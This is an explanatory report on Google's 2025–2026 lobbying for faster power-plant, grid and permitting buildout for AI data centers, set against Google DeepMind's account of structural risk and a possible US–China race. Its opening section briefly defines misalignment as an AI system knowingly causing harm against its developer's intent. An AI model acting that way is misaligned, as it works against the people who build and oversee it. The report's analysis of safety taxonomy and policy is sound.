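# Google's Energy and Data-Center Advocacy and the US–China AI Race

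## Structural risk and the electricity behind AI

The largest data centers that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models now draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Google, one of the biggest operators, wants the US government to make that electricity easier to get. It made fifteen policy proposals in *Powering a New Era of American Innovation* (May 2025), and its executives sometimes point to China to support them. A month earlier, researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had warned that competition could lead developers into a "race to the bottom on safety". People who study AI policy disagree about whether Google adds to that pressure by asking the government to speed up the construction of data centers and the power plants and lines that supply them. The answer depends in part on what the DeepMind researchers wrote and on how much AI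 a given amount of electricity can support.

### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

The warning comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues. The paper focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that matches the top one percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It addresses "severe harm", meaning harm large enough to damage humanity significantly, and groups the ways this could happen into four areas according to the kind of remedy that might work.

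In misuse, a user deliberately gets an AI system to do harm that its developer did not intend. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Mistakes are harms the system causes without knowing it. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might burn out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

Structural risks are harms "arising from multi-agent dynamics involving multiple people, organizations, or AI systems", which nobody could have prevented "simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls". A diagram in the paper lists the main driver of each risk area: a hostile user for misuse, a hostile AI for misalignment, the complexity of the world for mistakes, and "Incentives, culture, etc." for structural risks.

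Shah and colleagues then set structural risks aside. They argue that each one tends to need its own approach, and that a developer is badly placed to supply it because the remedy is often a new norm or institution. People may also first have to decide politically what would count as a solution. Shah and colleagues think technical work helps a little, since a regulator can ask more of AI systems once developers know how to train them toward arbitrary targets. They cover only the technical half of the problem and call governance "equally if not more important". The laboratory's public summary, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), by Dragan, Shah and colleagues, uses "accidents" where the paper uses "mistakes", and calls a coordinated international approach to governance critical.

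None of the wording on structural risk so far mentions a race. The phrase "race to the bottom on safety" stands in the paper's extended abstract, before the four areas come up, as a reason for wider agreement on standards and best practices. The detailed section on structural risks, some fifty pages later, gives a list of examples:

- For individuals: AI companions that crowd out real relationships, a weaker sense of achievement, and uncertainty about which information to trust.
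- For societies: a gradual loss of human control, misinformation and inequality, entrenched dictatorship, values that everyone's reliance on one assistant locks in, and the moral status of AI systems that might be conscious.
- For the world: a shift in the balance between attack and defence, for instance if AI makes deniable attacks easier.

The list doesn't include races between companies or states, but Shah and colleagues present it as "some examples", so the omission doesn't mean they exclude races from the category. They discuss races in a paragraph on governance in the introduction. In a race dynamic, each competitor becomes less cautious because it expects rivals to gain if it does not. Shah and colleagues observe that if one incautious developer presses ahead, restraint by the others may achieve little. They leave this out of scope too, as a matter that needs wider public engagement.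 In their discussion of mistakes, they also mention competitive pressure as a reason armed forces might deploy AI despite the danger.

That observation about restraint nearly matches the definition of structural risk, since the harm would still occur if one developer changed its behaviour. It is therefore fair to treat a race dynamic as a structural risk in Google DeepMind's sense, though the laboratory does not list it as one. The fit is imperfect because the detailed section describes structural harms as developing over so long a time that people could in principle counteract their causes, and a race is worrying largely because it takes that time away.

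### Where the idea came from

Shah and colleagues cite *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an essay by Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe for the legal and security site Lawfare. Dafoe, then at Oxford, is also an author of the Google DeepMind paper. In 2019 most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed, when much of the danger may come from earlier steps. Their example was the railways of 1914. According to one account of the First World War, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them, but they may still have helped cause the war.

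Someone who thinks about misuse asks how to change the malicious person, and someone who thinks about accidents asks how to make the engineer more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed asking whether the level of risk would stay about the same after either change. With an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply the idea of structural risk in two directions. AI can change the situation in which people make decisions, as when better surveillance makes a state doubt that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. The situation can also change how people build AI, and here the essay focuses on competition. Its main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations, in their account, showed that the car had detected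 the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of cutting the unit. Career and market pressure thus helped cause what would ordinarily be called an accident.

Legislatures, agencies and courts can change such pressures for every firm in a country at once, but no authority can do so between countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the problem was harder there, though they pointed to the Montreal Protocol on ozone as a case where states managed it. Most of the examples in Google DeepMind's list belong to the first direction, AI's effect on society, while the dispute over Google's electricity requests belongs to the second, society's effect on AI. Google is one firm among several, and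 the competition would continue if it stopped lobbying in Washington. By the essay's reasoning, its lobbying could still matter, because a company that pushes for a faster buildout may be helping to set the conditions under which every developer works. How much it changes those conditions depends on the effect of the added electricity.

### From a gigawatt to a training run

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers in it until it performs well on its data. Using the trained model, called inference, takes far less arithmetic per request but happens for millions of requests. Both run on specialized chips, so compute, the computing power available for training and running models, depends on the number of chips and the electricity to run them. Shah and colleagues name compute as one of three long-run drivers of AI progress, along with data and better algorithms, and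 cite an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024.

Much of the electricity used for AI never reaches a graphics processor. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimates that each watt a graphics processor draws at peak requires another half a watt or so for the rest of its server. Network switches and other computing equipment raise the total by a further 14%, and cooling, lighting and conversion losses then add about 40%. The facility therefore needs 2.44 watts for every watt at the processor. For companies such as Google and Amazon, which run very large fleets of their own, Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a lower final overhead of 20% at peak.

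Epoch AI also estimates the power and compute of individual sites from satellite images, permits and company documents. It expresses compute in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. The power figures below are estimates as of November 2026 and cover only computing equipment (IT power). The last column is a simple division.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per GW |
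|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 0.79 million |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1.18 million |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1.24 million |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 1.21 million |

The last three sites have close to 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts). Amazon's New Carlisle site, which uses the company's own Trainium chips, has a third less per gigawatt. The calculation below uses the higher ratio to estimate the training run that a new 1 GW grid connection could support.

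1. Dividing 1 GW by 1.2 for cooling and other overhead leaves about 833 MW for computing equipment.
2. At 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, 833 MW runs about 1 million of them. The number of physical chips is smaller, because a newer Nvidia chip counts as more than one H100.
3. One H100-equivalent performs at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch AI takes to be usual in large training runs. A million of them reach about 2 × 10²¹.
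4. Ninety days contain 7.8 million seconds, so the theoretical maximum is about 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations.
5. Real runs fall well short of the maximum, because chips wait for data and for one another. If the run achieves a third of it, which is an assumption and the softest number in the chain, the total is about 5 × 10²⁷ operations.

That is ten times the largest training run known in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI put at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It is about 250 times the run for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, if GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, as figures in Shah and colleagues' paper imply. Developers seldom publish these totals, so larger runs may already exist.

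Two outside estimates suggest that the result is about right. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10²⁷ operations needs at least 200,000 processors. A fifth of the million processors in the example would do that much in 90 days, so the two agree if his processors are roughly H100s and his run lasts about three months. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could complete around 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in 90 to 100 days. Lee assumed 16-bit arithmetic, which halves a chip's speed. On that basis the example gives about 125 runs, for a site with nearly a third more IT power than Atlanta has today. The remaining gap is within the uncertainty in the power figures, which Epoch AI expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about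 80% of the time.

The total also depends on the choice of ninety days. GPT-4 took about that long to train, but Epoch AI finds that frontier training times have since grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and that beyond roughly nine months developers would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. A nine-month run on the same gigawatt would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations.

In practice, no developer devotes a whole site's output to one final training run for long. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other development work. Inference for customers uses additional compute. A gigawatt thus supports many uses at once, including safety research and some work that is plainly useful to the public, and Google does not distinguish among them in its requests.

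Electricity is a small part of the cost of running an AI data center. Epoch AI models a typical 1 GW site in the United States at $8.5 billion a year, including chips, buildings and land. Its inputs for price, overhead and average use imply an electricity bill of about $590 million, or 7% of the total. A developer can afford expensive electricity much more easily than it can afford to leave tens of billions of dollars of hardware idle while it waits for a grid connection. This helps explain why Google's requests concentrate on faster permitting (the government approvals needed before construction) and new transmission lines.

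Demand for computing has also grown faster than efficiency. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the leading machines' computation per watt improved 1.34-fold a year while their power needs doubled annually. If those trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 would need 9 GW, thirty times what the leading machine used in March 2025.

Researchers disagree about this prospect. Shah and colleagues relied on a 2024 study by Sevilla and colleagues, who expected campuses of 1 to 5 GW to be available by 2030 and concluded that power would not stop training runs from growing at their historical rate. Nine gigawatts is well beyond that range. Construction has kept up so far. Doubling every year from 300 MW in March 2025 would give about 950 MW in November 2026, a level New Carlisle had already passed. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity,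 2026* (2026), Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028, when the same growth rate would require about 2.7 GW. The two series measure slightly different things, and plans change. If the gap is real, developers will be short of power before the end of the decade, and faster approvals would then bring them more compute sooner.

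## What Google asks of government on electricity

Google bases its case for faster approvals on a forecast of faster growth in electricity demand. American electricity use grew by only about half a percent a year in the 2000s and 2010s. In its May 2025 paper, Google expected the country to need another 128 GW before the end of the decade, and expected data centers to add 15 to 90 GW of demand by 2030.

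Google attributes the 128 GW figure to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, but its endnote cites a report by the consultancy Grid Strategies. The five-year forecast had more than tripled within a year, so at least one of the two versions must be far off.

The range for data centers combines forecasts with a count of requests to connect to the grid. The consultancy E3 reviewed thirteen projections and arrived at 15 to 30 GW, while McKinsey expected 50 to 60 GW. The top of the range comes from Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, which counted 93 GW of data centers in utilities' interconnection queues, the lists of projects waiting for approval to connect. A developer can file requests in several places for a single project, and Google acknowledges in an endnote that nobody knows how many of the requests are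 speculative.

Gallucci's *Inside the data-center energy race with Google and Microsoft* gives an intermediate projection. American data centers used 176 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total, and might use as much as 580 TWh by 2028. That increase would equal a constant draw of about 46 GW.

Efficiency gains could make any of these numbers wrong. According to Google's paper, data centers worldwide did 550% more computing in 2018 than in 2010 but used only 6% more electricity. A forecast that scaled 2010 electricity use in proportion to computing would have been about six times too high. Jonathan Koomey, one of the researchers behind that finding, says in Semafor's *Google wants to make AI's energy footprint a non-consideration* that demand is now growing faster than efficiency. Semafor reports that many utilities and equipment makers are nervous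 about building for a boom that may turn out far smaller than the most extreme forecasts. Lines and power plants last for decades, so if utilities build for 90 GW and only 15 GW arrives, somebody has to pay for the unused capacity.

### The fifteen proposals

Google makes 15 numbered proposals, with eight on generation, six on the grid, and one for a program to train electricians. The last column of the table below lists the bodies that would have to act.

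| | Proposal | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| **Generation** | Protect early nuclear projects against cost overruns | Congress |
| | Speed up nuclear licensing | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| | Produce nuclear fuel at home | Department of Energy |
| | Shorten environmental review and change how courts handle challenges to it | Congress |
| | Set deadlines for geothermal permits | Congress, states, federal agencies |
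| | Simplify the rules for carbon capture | Congress, Environmental Protection Agency |
| | Reward data centers for cutting their use when the grid is strained | FERC, Congress |
| | Keep energy tax credits | Congress |
| **Grid** | Make utilities consider grid-enhancing technologies | States, Congress |
| | Let utilities keep part of what those technologies save | Utility regulators |
| | Speed up approval of interstate lines | Congress |
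| | Plan the grid twenty years ahead | FERC, Congress |
| | Build regional electricity markets in the West | Western states, FERC |
| | Pay for more transformer factories | Congress |
| **Workforce** | Train more electricians | States, colleges, employers |

Google asks Congress to do at least part of the work in ten of its fifteen requests. Almost all of the requests would help any company that wants more power, including Google's rivals in AI.

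### Reactors, reviews and tax credits

Google makes three proposals on nuclear power, each meant to address a different obstacle. One obstacle is that the first reactor of a new design tends to cost far more than its builder planned. Later reactors benefit from the experience, so every utility has a reason to let another go first. Google wants Congress to expand the powers of the Department of Energy's loan office, or create some other protection against overruns, to reduce the first builder's potential losses. Taxpayers would carry part of that risk, and Google does not say how much.

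The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses new reactors and must also approve the restart of a closed plant, a longer operating life for an old one, and "uprates", which raise an existing plant's output. Google calls these procedures lengthy and complex. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 already requires the commission to reform them, and Google wants the commission to start working with developers before they apply and to set reasonable time limits for license amendments. Restarts and uprates could add power soonest because most of the plant is already built.

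Fuel is the remaining obstacle. Mined uranium goes to a conversion plant, which turns it into a gas, and then to an enrichment plant, which raises the share of the isotope that splits easily. According to Google in 2025, the United States mined very little uranium, had no domestic conversion, and had only two commercial facilities to enrich fuel for advanced reactors. Google asks the administration to set benchmarks for carrying out the Nuclear Fuel Security Act, which requires the Department of Energy to increase production.

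Environmental review affects nearly every kind of project on the list. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency must study a project's effects before approving it. For a large project, this study is an environmental impact statement, which opponents can challenge in court. Google says these statements average three years and more than 1,200 pages for infrastructure projects. It proposes wider use of "categorical exclusions", which let an agency skip the full statement for a class of projects that normally do little harm. One example it gives is geothermal drilling on already developed land. Google also wants Congress to reform judicial review but does not specify what limits it wants.

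Geothermal developers also need federal leases and drilling permits, and Google asks Congress to set deadlines for both. Carbon capture strips carbon dioxide from a gas plant's exhaust and stores it underground. Each state has its own rules for the pipelines that carry the carbon dioxide, and no federal body has clear authority over their routes, so Google wants Congress to create that authority.

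Google wanted Congress to keep the tax credits for carbon capture (Section 45Q of the tax code) and clean electricity (48E and 45Y). Section 48E covers part of the investment in a new clean plant, and 45Y pays for each unit of electricity the plant produces. Section 6418 lets a developer sell its credits to a company with a larger tax bill, which matters to a young firm that has no profits and so no tax to reduce. Turk (2025), testifying to a House committee in April, estimated that repealing 45Y and 48E would cost households $140 to $220 a year and delay AI development.

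### Lines, sensors and transformers

Google's energy staff see the grid as the harder problem. In January 2026 Marsden Hanna, who leads the company's energy policy work, called transmission "the number one challenge" at an event held by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. *Google Executive Warns US Power Grid Isn't Keeping Up* (Gairola, 2026) reports that one utility told Google it would need twelve years just to study a connection. Google's stopgap is colocation, putting the data center beside a power plant and hoping to connect both to the grid later.

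A transmission line that crosses several states needs approval from each state's utility commission and rights of way from landowners. If a line carries power from wind farms in one state through a second to a city in a third, the middle state gets the towers but little of the power, and its commission may refuse to make its customers pay. Google says disputes over who benefits, and therefore who pays, help stretch planning and permitting to a decade or more. It recommends the transmission provisions of the Energy Permitting Reform Act of 2024, which would set a standard process for dividing costs and streamline approval of large lines in the national interest. That bill had lapsed with the previous Congress, so Google was asking lawmakers to revive it.

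Grid-enhancing technologies let existing power lines carry more electricity. Some are sensors that show when a line can safely carry extra power, as on a cool and windy day, and others steer electricity away from crowded lines toward ones with room. Google cites studies estimating that these technologies could add up to 100 GW of transmission capacity. That is the highest estimate, and it measures only how much power the lines could move, so a data center would still need a power plant to supply it.

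Google says utilities don't use more of this technology, despite its low cost, because most states pay them a fixed return on every dollar they invest. At a return of 10%, a utility earns $50 million a year on a $500 million power line and $1 million on $10 million worth of sensors, even if the sensors do much of the same job. Google wants utilities to keep part of the money these tools save their customers, and it wants states and Congress to require planners to consider them.

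Testimony to the Senate Energy Committee supports the claim of speed, describing better conductors and grid-enhancing technologies as quick and very affordable. It also reports that about 90% of the first group of long-range projects planned by MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, were upgrades along existing routes. Data Center Frontier's *Google and CTC Global Partner to Fast-Track U.S. Power Grid Upgrades* (2025) reports that Google itself announced a partnership in June 2025 with CTC Global, a maker of advanced conductors.

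Demand response means that customers use less electricity when demand peaks. Utilities size the grid for those few hours of the year, so a data center that cuts back then needs less new grid equipment. Google wants FERC to work with grid operators and utilities on how to reward data centers that do this. According to *DCAC Presentation* (Zuckerman, 2026), a set of Google slides, the company tried demand response with a public utility in The Dalles, Oregon, and has since extended it to sites from Nebraska to Taiwan.

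Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on its way to the user, took 36 to 48 months to arrive when Google wrote its paper. The few companies that make them hesitate to build factories that take a long time to pay off. The Defense Production Act lets the government invest in manufacturing capacity, and Google asks Congress to renew it for energy supply chains and then appropriate the money. FERC already requires regional planners to look twenty years ahead, and Google wants Congress to write that requirement into law. Google also wants states in the West, where 38 authorities run largely separate grids, to join regional markets.

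Construction also needs electricians. Google says nearly 10,000 leave the trade each year while about 7,000 enter it, and cites a McKinsey estimate that data centers and factories will need 130,000 more electricians by 2030. Its charitable arm is funding training for 100,000 working electricians and 30,000 apprentices. Google wants governments to make it easier for states to recognize each other's licenses and to increase the number of apprenticeships.

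Even with faster permits, a reactor or interstate line takes years to build, so most of its effect on AI would come in the 2030s. Upgraded lines and flexible data centers could help before 2030, when the trend in computing suggests developers will face a power shortage. They also attract the least environmental opposition of these proposals because they need little new land.

### Who pays

None of the fifteen proposals dealt with how to divide the cost of new power plants and lines between data centers and households, the question that dominated the debate by early 2026. On February 24, Hanna testified for Google at a hearing on data centers held by a subcommittee of the House science committee. "At Google we pay our way," he said, according to Roll Call's *Trump touts push to contain AI energy costs* (2026). He meant that the company pays for all the electricity it uses and writes its contracts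 to cover the extra infrastructure its sites require.

Hanna also asked Congress for less permitting bureaucracy, a federal system for approving transmission lines, and more certainty for energy projects that need permits. This account comes from Citizen Portal's *House subcommittee presses for faster transmission and permitting* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the hearing, but Google made the same three requests in its own paper four months later. The package is narrower than the 2025 list and leaves out tax credits.

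Members of the subcommittee asked about electricity bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, described one scenario in which data centers drive up costs and another in which new power plants create a surplus that lowers prices. Emilia Sykes, the senior Democrat, wanted strong safeguards in place before construction. Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon cited her state's law requiring large customers to pay for the upgrades they make necessary. Paige Lambermont of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested going further and letting private utilities serve large customers entirely apart from the public grid.

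That evening President Trump announced a "ratepayer protection pledge" in his State of the Union address. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it on March 4. Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies agree to:

- build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers and pay its full cost;
- pay for all the upgrades to power lines and related equipment that the sites require;
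- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay for the power and equipment "whether they use the electricity or not";
- hire and train people locally;
- coordinate with grid operators and, where possible, lend their backup generators in a shortage.

The White House's companion *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) calls the pledge a guarantee that data centers will not raise household electricity costs. But the pledge is voluntary, and its five commitments include no penalty for a company that breaks them.

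Electricity is a small part of the cost of a large AI site, so Google can reasonably promise to pay more for power if the promise helps it connect to the grid sooner.

In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) asked for an "Eisenhower Highway Program" for the electric grid. The comparison suggests large public spending, since the federal government paid 90% of the interstate highways' construction cost, but Google describes a "public-private initiative" and names no sum. Its specific requests are federal permitting reform and a law enacting the provisions of the pledge. Electricity takes up about a page of the paper, which also proposes an industry-funded standards body for the most advanced AI models, called a FARO, and covers jobs, child safety, copyright and privacy.

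Google already had two kinds of contract that put the pledge's ideas into practice. The Capacity Commitment Framework, which a utility first adopted in early 2025, protects other customers if a data center arrives late, uses less power than expected or closes. Google's slides list five parts:

1. The terms depend on the amount of power that the customer requests.
2. The customer makes a long-term financial commitment.
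3. It pays a guaranteed minimum, however little electricity it uses.
4. It puts up collateral at the start, so the utility can recover money if the customer fails.
5. It pays fees, known in advance, if it cuts its request or cancels.

Missouri's utility regulator approved a version on November 24, 2025, under a settlement signed by Google, the state's large utilities, industrial customers and the Sierra Club. Power Magazine reports that the approved version sets minimum contracts of 12 to 17 years and requires collateral. In comments to Pennsylvania's regulator, Google supported requiring large customers to post collateral and pay for connection work that benefits only them. It also wanted utilities to make reasonable efforts to reassign unused capacity to other customers, which would lower the exit fee.

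The Clean Transition Tariff is meant to help utilities buy power from new, more expensive technologies. Regulators generally expect a utility to buy the cheapest suitable power, which rules out an expensive first geothermal plant. Under the tariff, the utility and a large customer choose a clean source that can run when the grid needs it. The customer covers the extra cost and receives full credit on its standard bill for the energy and capacity the plant provides. Other customers should pay no more than before. NV Energy in Nevada was the first utility to use the tariff, for 115 MW of geothermal power, and Google's slides list eight more states where it is under development.

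### Would data centers lower household bills?

In its June paper, Google goes beyond promising to do no harm and argues that data centers can lower household rates by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more electricity. The arithmetic holds under certain conditions, as a simple example shows.

A hypothetical utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year for lines, substations and power plants. Its customers buy 20 TWh a year, so each kilowatt-hour carries 5 cents of fixed cost, and a household that uses 10,000 kWh a year pays $500 toward those costs. A new data center then draws a steady 460 MW, or about 4 TWh a year. In each case below, all customers share the fixed costs evenly.

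| Case | Fixed costs a year | Sales | Fixed cost per kWh | Household's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1.0 billion | 20 TWh | 5.0 cents | $500 |
| Data center joins and the grid has room | $1.0 billion | 24 TWh | 4.2 cents | $417 |
| It requires $200 million a year in new equipment | $1.2 billion | 24 TWh | 5.0 cents | $500 |
| It requires $400 million a year in new equipment | $1.4 billion | 24 TWh | 5.8 cents | $583 |
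| The utility spends the $400 million and the data center closes | $1.4 billion | 20 TWh | 7.0 cents | $700 |

Households gain when the new equipment costs less per unit of new sales than the old system costs per unit of old sales. In this example, the threshold is $200 million a year. The Capacity Commitment Framework is meant to prevent the outcome in the last row. Its minimum payments and exit fees could keep the household paying $500 even after the data center leaves.

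The example also shows that Google's two claims are not equivalent. A promise to pay for incremental infrastructure covers only the data center's own $400 million of equipment. The other customers still cover the original $1 billion, so their bills neither rise nor fall. Their bills fall only if the data center also pays part of that $1 billion.

Fixed costs are only part of a bill. In regions with a wholesale market, the most expensive plant running at a given hour usually sets the price for all the others, so extra demand can raise everyone's electricity price. A rise of one cent per kilowatt-hour would cost the household in the example $100 a year, more than it could save in the best case. New power plants would relieve the pressure, but data centers can be built faster. Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, asked the Associated Press what happens when technology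 companies can "simply outbid grandma for power in the short run" (relayed in HumanXAI, 2026). Energy market experts said the pledge would not shield ordinary customers from the cost, according to *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026).

The evidence for Google's position is mostly projection. The June paper cites a 2026 analysis by E3 for the claim that data center growth can reduce rates. For a planned site in Minnesota, Google estimates in its slides that its contract with the utility Xcel Energy will bring other customers $1.1 billion in net benefits over fifteen years. The slides show no calculation, and the result will depend on future costs and prices. Eric Masanet, an energy researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has long complained about the poor data. He told the February hearing that the country cannot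 manage what it refuses to measure, as paraphrased in the Bren School's *Bren Professor Eric Masanet Testifies*. Some members of Congress evidently agree, because one of the bills before a House subcommittee in April would have FERC study the effect of data centers on utility prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Energy Subcommittee Hearing Focuses on Affordability, Grid Modernization* (2026).

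Google's claim is thus plausible for a place with spare capacity and a strict contract. It is much weaker for the whole country during a shortage, and Google cites a shortage as its reason for wanting the buildout.

### Google's own power supply

Google has been buying electricity on a large scale for over a decade. In March, *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Corio, 2026) put the total Google had added to the world's grids at more than 22 GW. Google's June paper gives a figure of nearly 35 GW under contract. The purchase of Intersect Power, which builds solar, wind and storage beside data centers, may explain much of the increase. Introl's *Google's $4.75B Intersect Power Acquisition* gives the price as $4.75 billion in cash plus debt and projects 10.8 GW of capacity by late 2028.

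Google converts these totals into homes inconsistently. In March it said 22 GW would supply 4.7 million American homes, and in June it said 35 GW would supply more than 28 million. An average home uses about 10,500 kWh a year, so the March figure implies plants that run at about a quarter of their maximum output, which is normal for a mix of wind and solar. The June figure implies about 96%, which is higher than even nuclear plants usually reach. The March conversion is more believable, and at that rate 35 GW would supply about 7.5 million homes.

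Google's individual deals cover most of the technologies in its proposals. It has agreements for small reactors with Kairos Power and geothermal power with Fervo, and is backing the restart of a closed nuclear plant in Iowa. The Minnesota contract includes 1,400 MW of wind, 200 MW of solar and a 300 MW battery that can run for 100 hours, along with $50 million for smaller batteries on customers' premises. Google says it covers the full cost. Such deals let a rich company get around some obstacles without waiting for Congress, but a reactor still needs a license and most of the power still has to travel over the grid.

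### Where the requests stand

Google lost part of its May 2025 request on tax credits within two months. The budget law that Trump signed in July 2025 kept the credits for nuclear, geothermal and storage projects that begin construction by 2033, and kept 45Q and the right to sell credits. But wind and solar projects must start construction by July 4, 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027 to qualify. Wind and solar make up most of the new capacity in Google's Minnesota contract.

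The administration has moved in Google's direction on nuclear power. Dallas Express' *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Signed* reports that Trump signed executive orders to change nuclear regulation and speed the deployment of advanced reactors, and that his July 2025 AI Action Plan aims to speed up permitting and modernize the grid. Executive orders can set agency deadlines, but protection against cost overruns would require money or loan authority from Congress.

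In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a Utah railway, that judges must give agencies wide latitude over what an environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) covers. The ruling gave Google some of what it wanted without legislation. The House passed the SPEED Act, a bill to speed up these reviews, before the February hearing. Rich McCormick, the Georgia Republican who chaired that hearing, said he did not want to eliminate environmental review (Davidson 2026, *Lawmakers split on speeding up data center permitting*). The parties still disagreed about how far to go in speeding up reviews.

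Of Google's requests, interstate transmission most needs a deal between the parties. At an April hearing, Republicans described permitting reform as the biggest step available, according to the Carbon Capture Coalition's *House EC Energy Sub Hearing on AI and the Grid* (2026). The parties disagreed over whether states could solve the problem alone or the federal government needed a larger role in planning and cost allocation. *Energy and Commerce lawmakers debate grid upgrades* (Siegel, 2026) reports that at a May hearing Republicans continued to resist giving the federal government more power to approve and plan lines. Google wants both faster permits, which Republicans favor, and federal authority over transmission, which Democrats favor. A compromise could deliver both, but a bill written by one party would probably leave one out.

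Other proposals have reached Congress only in a weaker form. Google had asked lawmakers to require planners to consider advanced transmission technologies, but one of the April bills would instead set up a public clearinghouse for information about them.

The promise to protect households has advanced faster. Almost 200 more signers joined the pledge in July, including utilities, more AI companies and nearly every Republican governor (Guillén, 2026, *Trump expands data center power price pledge*). In the same week, the House energy committee took up 29 bills, including a Ratepayer Protection Act. Matsui, a California Democrat, supported that bill as a starting point but said it was not enough (Matsui, 2026, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*).

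State regulators, including those in Missouri and Nevada, have meanwhile turned parts of the same idea into binding rules. These rules determine how a data center pays once a utility agrees to serve it, but they do not shorten a twelve-year wait for a connection study. Companies that can buy their own power plants, including Google, therefore have a growing advantage over those that cannot.

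## Where Google presents the buildout as a contest with China

Google could argue for all its electricity requests without mentioning a foreign rival, and its two main policy papers barely mention one. Its executives bring up China mostly in public remarks, often about subjects other than electricity.

How strongly Google presents the buildout as a contest with China matters for the argument over structural risk. Fear of a rival intensifies a race, so calling for America to lead in AI is a milder claim than warning of China pulling ahead. The table sorts ten public statements by whether Google or its executives named China, spoke more generally of American leadership or a race, or did neither. These are only a sample, as Google's executives speak in public far more often.

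| Date | Statement | Names China? | Leadership or a race? | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Caroline Golin, in a press report | In the reporter's words | Race, in the reporter's words | Main subject |
| March 13, 2025 | Comments on the AI Action Plan | Only on patents | Both | One of several subjects |
| March 2025 | Ruth Porat at Stanford | Yes, on AI competition | Leadership | Separate from China |
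| May 2025 | Energy policy paper | No | Leadership | Main subject |
| July 15, 2025 | Porat in Pittsburgh | No | Leadership | Main subject |
| January 20, 2026 | Porat in Davos | Yes, on foreign markets | Global competition | None reported |
| February 24, 2026 | Marsden Hanna at a House hearing | None reported | Race | Main subject |
| March 23, 2026 | Porat at CERAWeek | None reported | None reported | Main subject |
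| June 2026 | AI governance paper | No | Both, outside the energy section | One section |
| June 17, 2026 | Porat at the Economic Club of New York | Yes, on power lines | National security | A main subject |

### A lead that "is not assured"

The rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, caused shares in large American power companies to fall sharply in late January 2025. Investors suspected that its model was cheaper and more efficient than its rivals, which would mean AI needed less electricity than they had assumed. About two weeks later Caroline Golin, Google's global head of energy market development, said the country needed more power now. Newsio's *Google says U.S. is facing a power capacity crisis in AI race* (2025) attributes to her a warning of a power shortage "as the tech sector races against China". The warning about power is clearly Golin's, but the comparison with China may be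 the reporter's, since it comes in a paraphrase.

The White House was then collecting advice for an AI Action Plan meant to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", so its request for comments already assumed a contest. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google welcomed the goal and warned that although America leads the world in AI, "our lead is not assured". It added that policy decisions "will determine the outcome" of a global AI competition. On its blog, Google made the slightly weaker claim that these decisions "will shape" it.

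The filing's detailed recommendations begin with electricity. Google calls a possible lack of new supply the main near-term limit on AI infrastructure. It cites a projection that global data-center power demand for AI would rise by nearly 40 GW between 2024 and 2026. In this passage, Google asks for domestic transmission and permitting reform to supply data centers and other growing businesses, and does not mention China or any other rival.

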